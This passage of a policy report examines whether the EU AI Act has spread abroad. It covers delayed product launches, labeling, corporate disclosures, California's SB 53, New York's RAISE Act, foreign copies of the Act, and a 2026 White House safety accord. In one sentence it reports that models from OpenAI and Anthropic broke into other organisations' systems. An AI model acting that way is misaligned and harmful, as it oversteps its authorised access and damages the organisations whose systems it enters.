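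| Bans on social scoring and live face recognition by police | Unlikely through companies, since they mainly bind governments | No clear evidence |
| Telling people about chatbots and synthetic media | Likely for some, if customers value it | Labels have spread, but not clearly because of the Act |
| High-risk AI in medical devices and machinery | Likely | Too early: duties start in August 2028 |
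| High-risk AI for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Too early: duties start in December 2027 |
| High-risk AI for credit scoring and government services | Unlikely, because these markets are regional | Too early |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the Act covered them and forced early forks | Documents have spread, but changes to training are unproven |
| Similar laws elsewhere | Likely for parts of the Act, especially among the EU's trading partners | A few countries have adopted similar laws |

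Their most confident forecasts concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems. Their forecast for general-purpose models assumed that the Act would cover these models and that a lab would have to split off a separate EU version early in development. The final Act does cover them, but the second assumption may not hold, because a lab can often comply by adding tests and safeguards after training.

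They also took an optimistic view of the GDPR, citing a student thesis which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere. Frankenreiter checked more rights and found that the GDPR's protections had spread much less. If Frankenreiter is right, the GDPR is weaker evidence that the AI Act would have a similar effect.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* was more cautious the same year, predicting only a limited Brussels effect. It said the Act would affect AI systems in many countries and inspire similar laws, but argued that a true Brussels effect means the EU alone sets the worldwide standard. Its forecast looks more accurate so far, though neither forecast can be judged fully until the high-risk rules apply.

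### Products that reached Europe late

Siegmann and Anderljung did correctly foresee that companies would launch some products elsewhere first:

- In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries, none of them in the EU. It arrived there in July.
- In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from the EU that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
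- In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that could interpret images in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it published such models that September, the licence gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that other firms built with them.
- In December 2024 OpenAI launched its video generator Sora without the EU, Britain or Switzerland. It added them about twelve weeks later.

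The AI Act probably wasn't the main cause of these delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and companies mostly cited privacy or competition law. Britain and Switzerland also had to wait for Sora, although neither has an AI Act. But the delays show that a company can easily release products later in Europe than elsewhere. Most delays were short, which suggests that the European market is too valuable to abandon.

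During a dispute with Italy's data protection authority, OpenAI made three changes that each applied to a different region. In March 2023 the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Before the service returned in late April, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training. It also offered people in the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data and introduced an age check for new users in Italy. The company said the ban had not prompted the worldwide setting. Even if it had, OpenAI offered the means of legal objection only to Europeans, much as American websites limited the GDPR's rights to them.

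### Labels and summaries available everywhere

Companies label AI-generated content worldwide. Google introduced SynthID, an invisible watermark for images, in August 2023, and OpenAI began attaching information about their origin to its images in February 2024. The AI Act requires machine-readable marks of this kind, but both companies acted before the EU formally adopted it. They had also promised the White House in July 2023 to develop such tools.

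Other governments now require labels on AI content too. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's data since September 2025, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). California passed a law on marking AI content in 2024 and later moved its start to 2 August 2026, when the EU's transparency rules were then due to begin. A company subject to all three has good reason to build one labeling system, but the EU's rules would not be the only cause.

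The public summaries of training data are better evidence of European influence. Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five by January 2026. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 and estimated that another 20 models lacked a summary. It was published five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The timing of the increase strongly suggests that the approaching deadline made providers act.

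Once a summary is published, a novelist in Chicago can read it as easily as a novelist in Lyon. How much it helps either of them depends on how specific it is and on what copyright law lets them do next. Safety frameworks are less useful as evidence that Europe's rules spread, since most of the leading labs already had a single public framework before the Code existed.

### Companies that cite the Act

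The broadest data on the Act's influence come from a survey of company disclosures by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the survey covered 2,973 companies, and that 47% of those that cited the Act were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is "not yet broad-based" but visible and significant.

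The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, who give the total sample as 2,972 companies, found that 13% said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those cited the Act. Roughly 96 of the companies citing the Act were outside the EU, or 3% of the whole sample.

Most of the companies in the sample are also outside the EU, so one would expect many of the citations to come from there. The survey lists 676 firms under Europe, a category that excludes Britain. Even if all of them were in the EU, about 16% of EU firms cited the Act, compared with at most about 4% of firms elsewhere. EU firms were therefore around four times as likely to cite it.

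About 34 American companies accounted for 35% of the citations from outside the EU, and just over half of them were in information technology. Many of them sell in Europe. Hajdari writes that companies based outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it applies to them if people in the EU use their AI. An American software company that cites the Act may just be describing a law that binds it, so the citation isn't evidence of de facto spread.

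A citation is also weak evidence of a company's conduct. The Foundation used a language model to search companies' public documents and fill in a questionnaire, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. This method can't show whether a company's engineers have read the statements it finds. An opinion article on the same data, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, argues that mentions in company policies are not enough and that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful results.

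The same survey found that 72% of companies reported no impact assessment of their AI. Fowler, in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, puts it more strongly and says that these companies conduct none. The data don't support that, because a company may assess its systems without publishing the fact. The gap between words and evidence is still large:

| What companies reported | Share of all companies |
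|---|---|
| A strategy for AI | 43.7% |
| Oversight by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| A policy of human oversight | 12.4% |
| An assessment of effects on human rights | 7% |
| A register of the AI models in use | 2.7% |

Data protection assessments, which the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data, were the most common. Human oversight was much rarer than board oversight. This may be because companies adopt measures they can set up once and avoid those that need staff every day, but the survey can't rule out the simpler explanation that companies like to advertise their boards.

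Companies outside the EU that cited the Act reported strategies and board oversight more often than EU companies did. The Act may not have caused this difference, because large technology companies are more likely both to cite it and to have such structures anyway. To find an effect, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after they began to cite the Act, and check evidence other than the companies' own publications.

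### California and New York

California is the clearest case of a legislature outside the EU requiring frontier labs to take measures recommended in the EU Code. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

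| | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Published | Published |
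| Report on a new model | To the AI Office | Published | Published |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main duties in the EU and California match closely, but under the EU's rules a lab gives officials a detailed file that the public can't see. California requires the lab to publish its framework, though the lab may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A researcher in Berlin may therefore learn more about an American lab from California's law than from the EU's.

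SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. This targets companies that don't follow their own policies (policy–practice decoupling), but not policies that fail to achieve their purpose even when followed (means–ends decoupling). It also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. The penalty is small too. For a large lab, the EU's maximum fine could be several hundred times California's fine for one violation.

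The similarity doesn't prove that California copied Europe. State legislators had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 then followed recommendations from an expert group that he had appointed. Both the Code and SB 53 also built on frameworks that the labs had already written, so the rules could be similar even if neither government had looked at the other's work.

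### OpenAI's request and federal preemption

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a lab as meeting the state's requirements if the lab had signed the EU's Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI's lobbying resembles the lobbying Vogel described. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected large AI companies to lobby for EU-style rules elsewhere, although they knew of only one EU measure that had spread this way, a scheme for environmental management. But Vogel's exporters wanted their rivals to face the same costs, while OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of duties. Its proposal would have left a company that sold nothing in Europe to deal with California's rules on its own.

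SB 53 became law without that provision. It lets the state's emergency services office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but not the EU Code. A lab can reuse much of its work for both SB 53 and the Code, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers several laws in one document. But a lab must still publish what California requires and send the AI Office the information the EU requires.

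Federal law could override the state rules, which is called *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other officials to draft a federal bill that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so preemption needs either an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

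The result also matters outside America. If SB 53 fell and nothing replaced it, labs would still have to write most of the same documents for the EU's AI Office, but they would no longer have to publish them.

### Copies abroad and their critics

Outside the United States, countries that have passed AI laws have rarely copied the whole EU AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, one of the first broad national AI laws outside the EU, took effect in January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Japan's law promotes AI and contains no penalties.

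*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, named Canada and Brazil as the large economies closest to the EU's model. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended parliament. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Greenleaf counts Chile as another country that borrowed from the Act.

CEPA also suggested that one shocking failure could prompt governments to look for a ready-made law. A failure somewhat like this happened in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The American government responded with a voluntary agreement.

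Several scholars doubt that the AI Act will spread abroad as the GDPR did. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has argued that it will not trigger a Brussels effect. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent than it was when the EU regulated online shops and social media. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* concludes that the Act's influence better fits a pattern in which governments try their own versions and learn from each other's results. South Korea, Japan and California seem closer to this pattern than to adopting a finished standard.

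Marco Almada and Anca Radu raise a different objection, which applies even if the AI Act spreads. According to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), they argue that the Act relies on the methods of product safety law, so countries that copy it may get weaker protection than the EU's own policy goals require. For example, a hiring tool can have complete technical files and still reject applicants unfairly. In Europe, those applicants can also turn to the GDPR, discrimination law and the courts, but a country that copies only the AI Act does not get those protections with it.

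Poorer countries may have particular trouble with a law copied from the EU. The EU's approach depends on technical standards, testing organisations and officials who can judge a company's documents. A government without these may collect documents that nobody examines, while local start-ups pay to produce them. Poorer countries also have less leverage over foreign AI labs, which could leave a small market without losing much revenue. Their priorities may differ from the EU's too, for instance if a model's safeguards work well in English but badly in the languages most of their citizens speak.

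Still, copying the AI Act spares a government the expense of drafting a law from nothing, and a country that trades heavily with the EU gains from having compatible rules. A government can also borrow part of the Act and leave out what it can't enforce. But copying a law doesn't guarantee results. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that more than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's product liability directive, although it had produced few court cases even in Europe.

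Some African governments have looked outside the EU for a model. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO report that Nigeria, Kenya, Mauritius and Ghana used UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI for national plans published in 2025, though UNESCO has an interest in showing that governments use its Recommendation. The Recommendation is not binding, so these governments could use its principles without first building an authority to enforce them.

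### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several technology companies announced a voluntary agreement on AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also said they would try to stop their AI from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

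The administration presented its agreement with AI companies as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was also considering whether to make the agreement binding.

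At first the commitments had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable for the six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a schedule for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

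Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The audit is also narrow. If designers intended a model to answer almost any request, an auditor could find that it works as intended even though it is dangerous. Facebook's auditor had a similar problem when it accepted the company's own definitions. Like Facebook, the labs will choose their own auditors.

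The accord could still add a safeguard at Meta and xAI, which have not accepted the whole EU Code and whose frameworks did not mention audits in autumn 2025. Both companies have now promised the US president that they will hire an auditor by the end of the year.

The accord would compete with the EU's rules if companies used it to argue that Europe should accept their own standards, or if the US government treated European demands that go beyond it as an attack on American firms. Meta, for instance, could point to a clean audit when the Commission asks how it complies without the Code.

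It could also make the Commission's work easier. The AI Office can demand information, and it could use that power to obtain an auditor's report written for the White House under an American promise that carries no penalty. If the report identified a weakness, European officials could ask what the lab had done about it.
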